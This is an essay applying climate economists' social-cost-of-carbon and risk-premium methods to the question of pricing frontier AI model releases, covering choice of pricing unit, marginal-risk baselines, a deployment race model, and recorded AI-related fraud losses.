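# Pricing the release of frontier AI models with a catastrophic risk premium

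## What a social cost measures and what a risk premium adds

Climate economists put a price on a ton of carbon dioxide by estimating the damage it will do. Some add a risk premium, because people will pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk of a disaster. The same method might work for pricing the release of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A company releases a model when it sells access to it or publishes it for anyone to run. Either step can lead to small, frequent harms, such as fraud, and carries some chance of a very large one, such as an epidemic started with the model's help. Much of the loss would fall on people who neither built the model nor paid for it.

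A power company that burns coal pays for the coal but not for the harvests that fail elsewhere as the climate warms. Economists call the lost harvests an external cost. Because the company doesn't pay for them, it burns more coal than it otherwise would. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which equals the harm that an activity does to others. Under such a tax, the company emits a ton of carbon dioxide only when doing so is worth more to it than the damage that ton causes.

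For carbon, the rate of that tax is the social cost of carbon (SCC), which is the present value, in dollars, of the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. A present value is the lump sum today that counts as equal to a stream of losses in later years. The tax rate equals the SCC only if global warming is the sole market failure, as *The risk-adjusted carbon price* (van den Bremer and van der Ploeg, 2021) states.

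### The price of one ton

*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps for estimating an SCC. Researchers project population, output and emissions; model how the emissions change the climate; put a monetary value on those changes; and discount the future losses to a present value. The large computer models used for this are hard to inspect, but *A new way to price carbon* (Hambel, van den Bremer and Van Der Ploeg) offers a rule of thumb simple enough to work out by hand.

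World output in 2021 was about $115 trillion. If each degree of warming costs 0.9% of output, the loss is a little over $1 trillion a year. A trillion tons of carbon warm the planet by about 1.8 degrees, and since a ton of carbon makes 44/12 tons of carbon dioxide, one ton of carbon dioxide adds about half a trillionth of a degree. Multiplying the two figures gives a loss of about 51 cents a year per ton of carbon dioxide. This loss grows with the economy at 2% a year, and subtracting that growth from a 4% discount rate leaves a net rate of 2%. Dividing 51 cents by 0.02 gives a social cost of carbon (SCC) of about $25 per ton of carbon dioxide.

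The 0.9% in this sum is a damage function, a formula that converts a physical or technical cause into an economic loss. Here it is linear. In DICE, the widely used climate-economy model that William Nordhaus built, the loss rises with the square of the temperature. The OECD's *The social cost of carbon*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the DICE losses as 2.1% of output at 3 degrees of warming and 8.5% at 6 degrees. It compares an earlier version of that curve with one from the economist Martin Weitzman, who relied on expert opinion about climate tipping points. The two nearly coincide at 3 degrees, but at 6 degrees the loss on Weitzman's curve is half of world output. Nobody has experienced 6 degrees of warming, and the chapter acknowledges that fitting a curve at that level involves guesswork. Damage functions therefore have the least evidence behind them in the range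 where a catastrophe would fall.

### From expected loss to a premium

Someone who consumes $100,000 a year and faces a 1% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $500, which is the probability times the size of the loss. A risk-neutral person would pay at most $500 to eliminate the risk. A risk-neutral estimate of a social cost likewise averages the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, without adding a risk premium.

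Most people are not risk-neutral about large losses. Homeowners, as Kousky, Kopp and Cooke (2011) observe in *Risk Premia and the Social Cost of Carbon*, routinely buy insurance at prices well above their expected annual loss. The usual explanation is that a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them, and economists express this with a utility function, a formula for how much well-being a given level of consumption brings. Most climate models use the kind with constant relative risk aversion:

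u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by about γ%. When γ = 0, one more dollar is worth the same however much a person consumes, so the person is risk-neutral.

Kousky and colleagues define the risk premium by setting two situations equal. In one, the person bears the risk. In the other, the person pays for full protection and bears none. With d for the loss, p for its probability and RP for the premium:

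p · u(c − d) + (1 − p) · u(c) = u(c − p·d − RP)

The left side is expected utility, the average of well-being with and without the disaster. The amount in brackets on the right is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed level of consumption that the person likes as much as the gamble. Willingness to pay, the most the person would give up to remove the risk, is c minus the certainty equivalent. The risk premium is willingness to pay minus the expected loss, p·d.

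If γ is 2, utility is −1/c. With the numbers above, the left side is −(0.01/50,000 + 0.99/100,000), or −0.0000101, and the sure consumption with the same utility is $99,010. The person would pay up to $990 to avoid an average loss of $500, so the risk premium is $490.

If the gamble is instead an even chance of losing $1,000, the expected loss is still $500, but the premium drops to about $2.50. The premium depends on the size of the loss relative to what the person has, because losing half of it changes the value of a dollar to them far more than losing 1% does. A price can therefore count small, frequent harms at their average and add the premium only for catastrophes.

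Climate policy never removes a risk whole, and neither would holding back one AI model. Kousky and colleagues therefore give a second equation, for a measure that lowers the probability of disaster from p to p − Δ. The person still faces the disaster afterwards, only less often, and pays x for the improvement:

p · u(c − d) + (1 − p) · u(c) = (p − Δ) · u(c − d − x) + (1 − p + Δ) · u(c − x)

The payment x again splits into an expected loss, Δ·d, and a premium. (The published equation appears to omit d from the disaster state on the right, where it is needed.) Cutting the chance from 1% to 0.9% is worth about $97 to the same person, of which $50 is expected loss and $47 is premium. A release that raised the chance from 1% to 1.1% would require about the same amount in compensation.

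### Three pieces under two names

People often describe a price of this sort as having two parts, a central estimate and a "risk premium" for catastrophe. It has three:

price = ordinary harm + expected catastrophic loss + risk premium

Ordinary harm is the expected loss from events below some stated size, for which some record of losses exists. Expected catastrophic loss is the probability of a catastrophe times its cost or, for a single act, the change in that probability times the cost. The risk premium is what people would pay on top of the expected catastrophic loss to avoid the risk, and the two together make up the catastrophe term. Only the premium depends on risk aversion, γ, and it is zero when γ is zero.

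Most of the "risk premium" in the climate rule of thumb is expected loss. When Hambel and colleagues add recurring climate disasters to their $25 SCC, it rises to about $136, and they describe the whole increase as a risk premium. But risk aversion enters their disaster term only through a factor of 1.0872, which raises the average loss per disaster from 1.5% to 1.63% of the world's capital stock. Without that factor, and with the discount rate held fixed, the SCC is still about $127, so all but about $9 of the increase is expected loss. This $9 premium is small despite a high γ of 5.35 because the disasters in their calculation are frequent and each destroys a small share of the world's capital, much like the even chance of losing $1,000.

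A critic who thinks governments should be risk-neutral can object on that ground to the $9, but not to the other $102. Much of the apparent dispute about caution in AI is about probabilities and the size of losses.

The premium is also disputed. US government guidance of 2003 made risk neutrality the default for public projects, though it allowed exceptions on reasonable grounds. The rationale for such a default is that a large society can spread a loss thinly. Litterman, in *What is the Right Price for Carbon Emissions*, gives the example of fire insurance. Fires strike different houses at different times, so an insurer can pool them, and the fair price is the discounted average loss with no allowance for risk aversion. (An individual homeowner would pay more, but does not have to if insurers compete.) Nobody can pool a disaster that strikes everyone at once, so Litterman argues that society's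 own aversion to risk has to set a premium for that kind of risk. I find no good reply to this when the loss is global, as it would be in a true AI catastrophe.

The premium may not be positive, either. The two-state equation gives the person the same consumption, c, whether or not the disaster comes. But if the damage arrives only in futures where growth has made everyone much richer, a dollar lost then hurts less than a dollar lost today, and the premium can turn negative. Nordhaus found a negative premium for climate change, but Kousky and colleagues object that his analysis left out catastrophes severe enough to leave a hot world poor. The sign is also uncertain for AI, because the systems that might cause a disaster might also bring rapid growth beforehand.

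### What the central estimate already contains

The size of the risk premium also depends on whether the central estimate is a best guess or a true mean. A best guess comes from running a model once with the most likely value of each input, while a true mean averages the losses across the whole range of inputs. The two differ whenever damage rises faster than its cause. Suppose warming of 1, 3 and 5 degrees are equally likely, and damage follows the DICE curve. The middle case gives a loss of 2.1% of output, but the average loss is about 2.7%, because the hot case adds more than the cool case takes away.

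When bad outcomes have a long tail, the average can be far higher than the most common value. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2025) collects published estimates and finds that the most common value is between $25 and $50 per ton of carbon, while the weighted mean is $207, more than four times as high. The spread partly reflects disagreement among economists over matters such as discounting, so it is not a forecast of damage.

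A best guess of the social cost that leaves out catastrophe needs both the expected catastrophic loss and the risk premium added to it. Only the premium is needed if the estimate is a true mean that covers catastrophe, because the mean already includes the expected loss. But a mean covers only the events that modelers include. Rennert and colleagues average 10,000 runs to reach $185 per ton of carbon dioxide, but they count four kinds of damage (to health, farming, energy use and coasts) and approximate a single tipping point, the rapid breakup of the Antarctic ice sheet. The expected loss from other catastrophes would still have to be added.

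The newer social cost figure already includes some risk aversion, because its method discounts each simulated future according to how rich people are in it, which gives more weight to damage in poor futures. Earlier US government estimates used one constant discount rate, and so implied no risk aversion. Adding a full risk premium would be fair for those older estimates, but would count some risk aversion twice in the newer one.

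### The question for AI

For this three-part sum to be a sound price for releasing an AI model, someone would have to estimate the release's marginal risk, which is the change it causes in the probability or size of harm. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but each AI model is different and enters a world that already has others. The price would also require a damage function that converts a model's capabilities into dollar losses, and AI has no equivalent of the physics that links carbon to temperature.

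The two-state equation requires a known probability p, but there is no past record from which to estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes. Kousky and colleagues cite evidence that people and insurers demand still more compensation for a risk when its probability is unclear, which economists call ambiguity. The equation also requires that the loss leave some consumption intact. If γ is 1 or above, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the equation implies that people would give up everything they have to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin. A usable price for a model release therefore requires a defensible probability, a loss that is less than total, and a value of γ that people would accept for losses far larger than any they have insured against.

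## What climate economists found when they computed the premium

Climate economists have been choosing catastrophe probabilities, loss sizes and values of γ since the early 1990s. The premiums they computed range from slightly below zero to many times the estimate that leaves out uncertainty. A few assumptions account for most of that range, and anyone pricing an AI release would have to make the same ones.

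### A catastrophe inside the damage curve

One of the first attempts began with a survey in which Nordhaus asked 19 experts how likely climate change was to cost the world a quarter of its output. The median answers, as reported in *Moving Forward with Incorporating “Catastrophic” Climate Change into Policy Analysis* (Kopits, Marten and Wolverton, 2013), were 0.5% for warming of 3 degrees by 2090, 3% for 6 degrees by 2175, and 5% for 6 degrees by 2090. Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer built such probabilities into the damage function of the 2000 version of DICE. They estimated what people would pay to eliminate the catastrophic risk, allowing for risk aversion, and counted that amount among the damages.

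Using the equation for full protection with γ = 4, removing the survey's 0.5% chance of losing a quarter of output is worth 0.23% of output, compared with an expected loss of 0.125%. For the 5% chance, the figures are 2.2% and 1.25%. The premium adds between 75% and 82% to the expected loss, so even with fairly strong risk aversion, the probability matters much more than γ. The probabilities are hard to trace. Kopits and colleagues point out that the survey values in Nordhaus and Boyer's book do not match the ones Nordhaus first published.

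Once a premium is inside a damage curve, later users can't easily see it. In *The DICE-99 Model*, a chapter of the same book, Nordhaus and Boyer explain that they set the coefficients of the global curve so that the resulting carbon tax would match the one from their regional model. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace the DICE damages used in the official US estimates of the time to that 2000 work, with some rescaling. Some risk aversion may therefore have entered those estimates through the damages, despite their constant discount rate.

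### What people would pay

Later researchers tried to compute the premium explicitly. Kousky and colleagues sort these methods into three groups: those that work from expected utility, those that change the discount rate, and those that give extra weight to the worst cases.

The simplest expected-utility calculation is by Heal and Kriström. In their model, society has a fixed income until some future year, when climate change may reduce it to one of several lower levels. Until then, society can pay a constant sum each year to prevent the change. The most it would pay is the sum at which the discounted well-being it gives up beforehand equals the discounted well-being it expects to save afterwards. Using inputs they considered plausible, Heal and Kriström put this maximum at between 0.1% and 8.1% of income. Because this is what society would pay to avoid climate change entirely, it includes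 the expected loss as well as the premium, and it can't be read as a price per ton. Still, an eighty-fold range in such a simple model is a reason to be cautious about the results of larger ones.

Anthoff, Tol and Yohe ran FUND, a more detailed climate-economy model, many times with uncertain climate inputs. With γ at 1.5 and people discounting the future by 1.1% a year out of pure impatience, uncertainty added about $60 to the price of a ton of carbon. With γ at 3 and impatience at 2%, the expected price was over $20,000 per ton of carbon, or about $5,000 per ton of carbon dioxide.

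Without uncertainty, that second set of inputs should have given a lower price. The standard utility function uses γ to measure both aversion to risk and aversion to inequality between generations. If our descendants will be richer than we are, a high γ makes their losses count for less. The usual formula sets the discount rate at impatience plus γ times the growth rate, so with growth of 2% a year the rate would rise from about 4% to 8%. Anthoff and colleagues found that the price falls at first as γ rises. Beyond some point, the few simulated futures in which people become very poor dominate the average, and the price climbs steeply. A reader therefore can't tell from the value of γ alone whether a high price reflects caution about disaster or a view about fairness between generations.

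Crost and Traeger used a version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, that separates aversion to risk from aversion to changes in consumption over time. Separating them raised the social cost of carbon by 70% at the start of the century and by 25% at the end. Uncertainty added another $40 to $80 per ton of carbon.

### The same evidence, combined in two ways

Newbold and Daigneault got their largest and smallest premiums from the same studies. They assumed that 3 degrees of warming would cut output by 2.5% and 10 degrees would halve it. They varied the distribution of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Willingness to pay was 15 to 20 times higher with one distribution than in a calculation without uncertainty, but the difference was negligible with a tighter distribution.

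Both distributions combine uncertainty ranges from the published literature. Newbold and Daigneault (2008), in *Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions*, made the wide one by averaging the ranges, which retains extreme values because any one of the studies might be right. For the narrow one, they treated the studies as successive pieces of evidence about a single quantity, so it includes a high value only if the studies jointly allow it. The right choice depends on whether the studies are independent. If they share data and methods, treating them as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

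Their "risk premium" is the full difference between the result calculated with uncertainty and the result calculated from best guesses, so the 15- to 20-fold increase reflects more than risk aversion.

Weitzman had proved, in what he called a dismal theorem, that a fat tail can make willingness to pay infinite. Newbold and Daigneault also tested how much willingness to pay depends on the far end of the tail. They used three distributions of warming, each with a median of 3 degrees and a 5% chance of more than 10, and calculated what a person should give up today for one certain extra dollar a century from now. With no uncertainty the answer was about 2 cents, and a thin-tailed distribution hardly changed it. A fat-tailed distribution gave 8 × 10^40 dollars when they included warming of up to 10,000 degrees, but about 2 cents when they included only warming of up to 50 degrees.

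For that distribution, the premium exceeded the original 2 cents only when the calculation included warming of nearly 3,000 degrees. The enormous number came entirely from temperatures that no climate scientist discusses. This doesn't show that tails are harmless, because the exercise used a mild damage curve. But a very large premium is of little use until someone has checked which outcomes produce it.

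### Why Nordhaus found a negative premium

Economists can also express the premium as a change in the discount rate, by treating a cut in emissions as an investment. In the standard theory of asset prices, the return that investors require is

required return = safe return + β × (market return − safe return)

where β measures how closely the investment's payoff moves with the economy. If cutting emissions pays off most when the economy is doing well, β is positive and the future benefits deserve a high discount rate. If it pays off most in a ruined world, β is negative and the rate falls below even the safe one, as with insurance.

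The present value of a future benefit depends heavily on β. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg use a safe return of 0.8% a year and a market return of 7.2%. A benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth $67 today at the safe rate and $3 at the market rate.

Nordhaus estimated the relationship in 2007 by running DICE 100 times, drawing eight inputs from normal distributions, including productivity growth, climate sensitivity and the size of damages. The hottest futures were rich ones, because fast growth brings more emissions, which made the premium negative. Kousky and colleagues repeat his illustration that someone with four mansions, one of them damaged by climate change, would not trade places with a cave-dweller in an undamaged world.

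The logic is sound for the futures he simulated, but uncertainty about productivity dominated his runs, and normal distributions leave out the catastrophes that would make a hot world poor. Newbold and Daigneault found a second cause of negative premiums in the DICE damage curve, which steepens at first and then flattens because losses can't exceed total output. Where it flattens, a wider spread of temperatures lowers the average loss. With this curve, they too got a negative premium for a modest climate policy.

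Another objection is that Nordhaus compared consumption with total warming, whereas a carbon price depends on the extra harm from a single ton. In *The Climate Risk Premium*, Lemoine (2015) points out that the first units of carbon dioxide trap more heat than later ones, so another ton adds less warming in rich futures with high emissions. He accepts that damages grow with consumption, which lowers the premium, but shows that in his model the other effects outweigh this whenever γ is above 1.

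In Lemoine's numerical version, uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon (SCC) by 35%, from $222 to $300 per ton of carbon dioxide. The separate effects of each uncertainty add up to only $34 of the $78 increase. The other $44 comes from combinations of uncertainties, especially the possibility that the climate is more sensitive than expected and the economy is also more vulnerable. His calculation assumes that warming slows economic growth. If warming only lowers the level of output, one of the effects he identifies could raise or lower the SCC.

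Nordhaus himself later reported that uncertainty raised the social cost of carbon in his regional model by about 8%. The negative premium of 2007 seems specific to the model and inputs used to calculate it, and it is a poor guide to catastrophes. But it does show that justifying a premium requires an argument about how rich people will be when the disaster comes.

### Weight on the worst cases

Some researchers avoid choosing a utility function. McInerney and colleagues take a weighted average of expected welfare and welfare in the worst outcomes, where the weight represents society's caution. They measure the second quantity as the average over all outcomes beyond a chosen percentile, such as the worst 5%, because the single worst case from a fat-tailed distribution gets worse as one runs more simulations. Kousky and colleagues suggest that the same formula could price a ton of emissions.

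Others set a limit on the probability of disaster and calculate the tax needed to meet it. Mastrandrea and Schneider found that a tax of $150 to $200 per ton of carbon in 2050 cut the chance of passing their threshold for dangerous climate change from about 45% to nearly zero. In McInerney and Keller's model, reducing the chance of a collapse in the North Atlantic's circulation to 1 in 10 required almost complete decarbonization. These methods make the ethical choice explicit, as a weight or a tolerable probability, but they don't determine what that value should be. They also require a model that connects the tax to the probability.

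### A formula and a falling price

Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg derived a rule that shows where a risk adjustment comes from. In simplified form:

carbon price = (D × Y × m) / (r + φ) × (1 + climate adjustments)

r = ρ + (ε − 1) × (g − ½γσ²)

D is the share of world output that an extra unit of airborne carbon destroys each year, Y is world output, m is the fraction of emissions that stays in the air, and φ is the rate at which that carbon decays. The discount rate r, already corrected for growing damages, depends on impatience (ρ), aversion to inequality over time (ε), growth (g) and the volatility of the economy (σ). With the main inputs, including a γ of 4.3, economic uncertainty lowers r from 6.8% to about 5.2%, which raises the price. If ε is below 1, it lowers the price instead.

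| Inputs | Price without uncertainty, per ton of CO2 | Price with uncertainty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to market returns | $4.1 | $6.6 | +59% |
| Less impatience, on ethical grounds | $11.5 | $39.8 | +247% |
| Matched to market returns, ε below 1 | $6.9 | $6.6 | −5% |

Uncertainty about economic growth accounts for $18.7 of the $28.3 increase in the second row. That part is probably too high, because the model assumes the whole economy is as volatile as the stock market. The rest comes from uncertainty about warming and damages, and γ affects it only through the discount rate. It is mainly the difference, described earlier, between a best guess and a true mean. None of it covers catastrophe in the strict sense, because the rule leaves out fat tails and tipping points.

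Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, include tipping points. Their model, EZ-Climate, is a decision tree of the kind traders use to value options, with decisions at a few dates from 2015 onwards. At each date society learns more about how fragile the climate is and chooses how far to cut emissions, and by 2300 the uncertainty is gone. Like Crost and Traeger, they separate risk aversion from attitudes to time. When they used the standard utility function instead, greater risk aversion drove the early carbon price almost to zero.

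Climate economists also split the price exactly into expected damage and a risk premium. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and a ton of emissions does $10 of damage in the good one and $30 in the bad one. The expected damage is $20. If an extra dollar is worth 0.8 in the good future and 1.2 in the bad one, where people are poorer, the average damage weighted by those values is $22. The $2 difference is the risk premium.

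In EZ-Climate the carbon price starts high, rises briefly in many runs, and then falls, whereas in most climate models it starts low and rises. Emissions cuts are most valuable as insurance early on, because nobody yet knows how severe the damage will be and bad news that arrives late is harder to act on. The price later falls because this insurance loses value as the uncertainty shrinks and because better technology makes cuts cheaper. Daniel and colleagues estimate that a five-year delay would cost 11% of consumption in each year of the delay.

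The price falls over time across their versions of the model, but the starting price depends heavily on the temperature at which catastrophe becomes likely and on how severe the catastrophe is. They set that temperature at 6 degrees and concede that the choice is "at best unduly conservative" and "at worst arbitrary."

### The official price in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new SCC estimates in 2023, with a central value of $190 per ton for emissions in 2020. Like Rennert and colleagues, the EPA accounted for risk aversion through the discount rates, and its central case used a γ of about 1.24. For a 5% chance of losing a quarter of output, that γ gives a premium of 18% of the expected loss, compared with 75% at γ = 4.

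The EPA's damage estimates also largely left out catastrophe. One of their three sources was a damage curve by Howard and Sterner, and Howard (2026) lists the version the EPA used as non-catastrophic. In *Few and not so far between*, Howard and Sterner found that their preferred curve raised the SCC to three to four times the DICE figure, and to four to five times when they added catastrophic impacts. Changing the damage curve thus affected the SCC much more than uncertainty did in Lemoine's calculation.

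US agencies no longer use these figures routinely. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group responsible for the official SCC and withdrew its estimates. In May the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it. In 2023 the office had revised Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, giving agencies more room to count risk aversion. Trump told the office to restore the 2003 text in a second order of January 2025, so agencies entered 2026 with risk neutrality as their default again.

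### What climate modelers have and AI analysts lack

All these disagreements rest on a physical model of warming that nearly everyone accepts in outline. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg could draw on 17 published models of how carbon leaves the atmosphere and 13 distributions for climate sensitivity. No comparable set of models links an AI system's capabilities to the probability of an epidemic or a failed power grid.

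A catastrophic risk can call for more caution or less, depending on whether the action being priced affects its probability. Kopits and colleagues describe work by Fisher and Narain on a catastrophe that ends the world. If emissions have no effect on its probability, the threat acts like a higher discount rate and justifies less effort to cut emissions, because the future may never arrive. The threat justifies more effort if emissions raise the probability. An analyst who can't tell whether a single AI model release changes the chance of disaster doesn't know which case applies.

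Climate modelers also have a common unit, the ton of emissions, so they can test and correct one another's figures. AI has benchmark scores and measures of computing power, but two models with equal scores may differ in their safeguards and in who can use them.

The measured record is the weakest of the three advantages. The record of physical causes is long, and van den Bremer and van der Ploeg checked their carbon model against 2,000 years of ice-core data. But they took the random variation they priced from the spread of projections for 2100, and it is about a hundred times larger than the variation in the ice-core record. The record of damages is thinner. Nordhaus and his colleagues assembled the DICE damage curve from studies of particular sectors and regions, and Nordhaus and Moffat add 25% for harms that the studies omit. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,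 notes that nobody estimated the curve from past output and temperatures.

There is no record for catastrophes. Kopits and colleagues found that modelers mostly chose the size of the loss by judgment and assumed it would happen all at once, although some of the events would unfold over centuries. In one study the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates within as little as 100 years, while no simulation by natural scientists had produced a collapse in under 1,000 years. Climate scientists could identify that error because they had a model of the ice. An AI analyst who assumes that a catastrophe would take a month, or a decade, has nothing similar to check the assumption against.

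## Defining the release to be priced and estimating its ordinary harm

A single price can apply to every ton of carbon dioxide because tons are small and interchangeable. Model releases are neither, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a release, and what the world would look like without it, before estimating the damage from one more.

### Choosing a unit

One option is to charge for each release. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier models, counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to let outsiders evaluate it. A flat charge per deployment would be easy to collect, but a developer would pay the same for a thousand users as for a billion. The charge would also encourage developers to release models less often, with a bigger jump in capability each time, or to keep them in-house.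 *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that internal systems often include the most capable versions and are among the least regulated.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to measure than capability, and regulators already rely on it. California's law covers models above 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that models above 10^25 have "high impact capabilities," as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. But a charge per operation would reward developers for reaching the same dangerous capability with less compute. A developer with strong safeguards would also pay the same rate as one with none.

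A charge could instead depend on how much a model is used. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and developers already bill for them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, mainly to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. Such a charge suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but is poorly suited to catastrophes, because a plan for a pathogen might take no more tokens than a long recipe. The same sentence also takes a different number of tokens in different languages and on different models, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for each family of models. A token charge would encourage shorter answers. It would also encourage users to run private copies, which would escape the charge because no tokens are sold.

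Charging developers for each year a model is available would reward them for withdrawing one that turned out to be dangerous, and a regulator could revise the charge as evidence arrived. This works only if the model can be withdrawn. A provider can quickly cut off access to a model on its own servers, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can take back published weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a model. The price of an open-weight release would therefore have to cover all later years of harm at once, as the SCC does for a ton of carbon dioxide.

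For internal systems, Mehta suggests multiplying training compute by a score for autonomy and a score for reach. Both scores run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model's product therefore falls when a rival builds a system more autonomous than any existing one, even though the model is as dangerous as before. That may be acceptable for ranking systems, but not for setting a price in dollars.

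The most workable unit to price is a year of access to a named model, with stated safeguards and terms of access. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous risk monitoring, explains that the terms should be included because a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment. Removing a safeguard or publishing the weights would then count as a new release with a new price.

### The world without the release

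To price a release's marginal risk, an analyst has to estimate

marginal harm = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can observe the last term, the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: human performance, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model.

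The marginal harm of releasing a given model depends on which other models would be available. Suppose a new model enables $10 million of fraud a week. If no similar model would exist that year, the release does $520 million of harm. If a rival would release a similar model six weeks later, and every fraudster would use that one instead, the release brings the fraud forward by six weeks and its marginal harm is $60 million. If having both models on the market also raises fraud by a tenth, the other 46 weeks add $46 million, for a total of $106 million.

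The third case is more realistic than the second. Williams and colleagues note that criminals may not know which model is most useful to them, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by combining two models. Accidents, such as those caused by bad health advice, increase with the number of people exposed, whichever company's model they use. The comparison is also hard to make because companies know little about each other's safeguards and, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

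### When every release looks harmless

According to Williams and colleagues, the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to competitors' models as of October 2025. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

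Other industries also compare new systems with old ones. European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers have no shared baseline, and the baselines they use keep changing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

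An exchange about the blog post *marginal risk is bs* shows how far marginal risk can fall below total risk. One participant reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The reply gave a counterexample with three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, with all three at work and 96% with two. Each developer can therefore say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, and the three contributions sum to 9.6 points, less than a tenth of the total.

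This is a good objection to one baseline, but not to pricing marginal risk in general. Suppose the three developers release in turn, and each pays for the risk it adds to the world as it stood just before its release. They pay for 80, 16 and 3.2 points, which sum to the full 99.2. Risk goes unpaid for only when each developer treats the other two releases as inevitable. Charging in order rewards going last, but dividing the total equally would avoid that. A price also has an advantage over a safety threshold here, because a threshold allows any number of increases in risk that are each too small to cross it.

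The baseline should include models that are already public and can't be withdrawn, along with expected releases from places the tax can't reach. It should leave out expected releases from rivals who would face the same tax, since the tax may stop those too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count their rivals' expected models, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

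### A race in which the cost of ruin cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how developers can fail to hold back without a charge, even though a global catastrophe would hurt them too. In its model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can match or exceed people at all cognitive tasks. The prize is worth V, the loser's share of it is S, and deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π. Otherwise a catastrophe occurs and each player loses D.

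leader's payoff = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower's payoff = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)·D, appears in both lines because the catastrophe hits both players, whoever caused it. A player deploys if leading pays more than following, and in that comparison the ruin term cancels:

deploy if V > I / ((1 − 2S)·π)

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player $1 trillion, and the loser gets nothing. Each player will deploy once the prize exceeds about $11 billion, although the leader's expected payoff is negative until the prize reaches about $122 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region." With a prize of $50 billion, the leader expects to lose $65 billion, but the follower expects to lose $100 billion, so both want to lead. If a catastrophe costs each player $2 trillion instead,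 the prize needed for deployment stays at $11 billion, but the prize at which the leader breaks even rises to $233 billion.

A player that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to go first, and that incentive grows with the cost of a catastrophe. If it expects a 90% chance of safety from itself and 85% from its rival, it believes that going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. That reduction is worth $50 billion to the player if a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion.

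The cancellation depends on the players choosing only between deploying and letting the rival deploy, without the option of both waiting while safety research improves the odds. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the feared loss exceeds the advantage of going first, but in that work the players choose before the race begins. An ordinary model release is also not winner-takes-all. As the loser's share approaches half, the prize needed to trigger early deployment grows without limit.

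Even so, the model gives a strong reason not to rely on developers' own fear of disaster. A charge that only the deploying player pays does not cancel out. In Tan's two-player version, liability must reach 2D to eliminate the suicide region, because D falls on both players.

### Ordinary losses with a record

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the most direct count of AI-related fraud, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, 22,364 complaints involved AI, about 2% of the total. They accounted for $893 million in reported losses, about 4% of the roughly $20.9 billion lost overall. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

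SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as a floor. The figure probably does undercount losses from fraud involving AI, since many victims never report it and others can't tell that AI wrote the messages. But it could overstate the harm caused by AI, because some of these victims would have lost money to a scam written by hand.

Recorded losses from cyberattacks vary even more. Victims reported about $32 million in ransomware losses to the FBI, or roughly $9,000 per complaint. The total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, and some victims report no loss. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026.

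IBM also found that one in four malicious breaches involved AI on the attacker's side, and that these cost $6 million on average. Attributing the extra $1 million to AI would be a mistake, because most of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, with a high concentration in financial services, where the average breach costs $6.3 million. IBM also sampled only breached organizations, so we can't tell from its data how many breaches AI caused.

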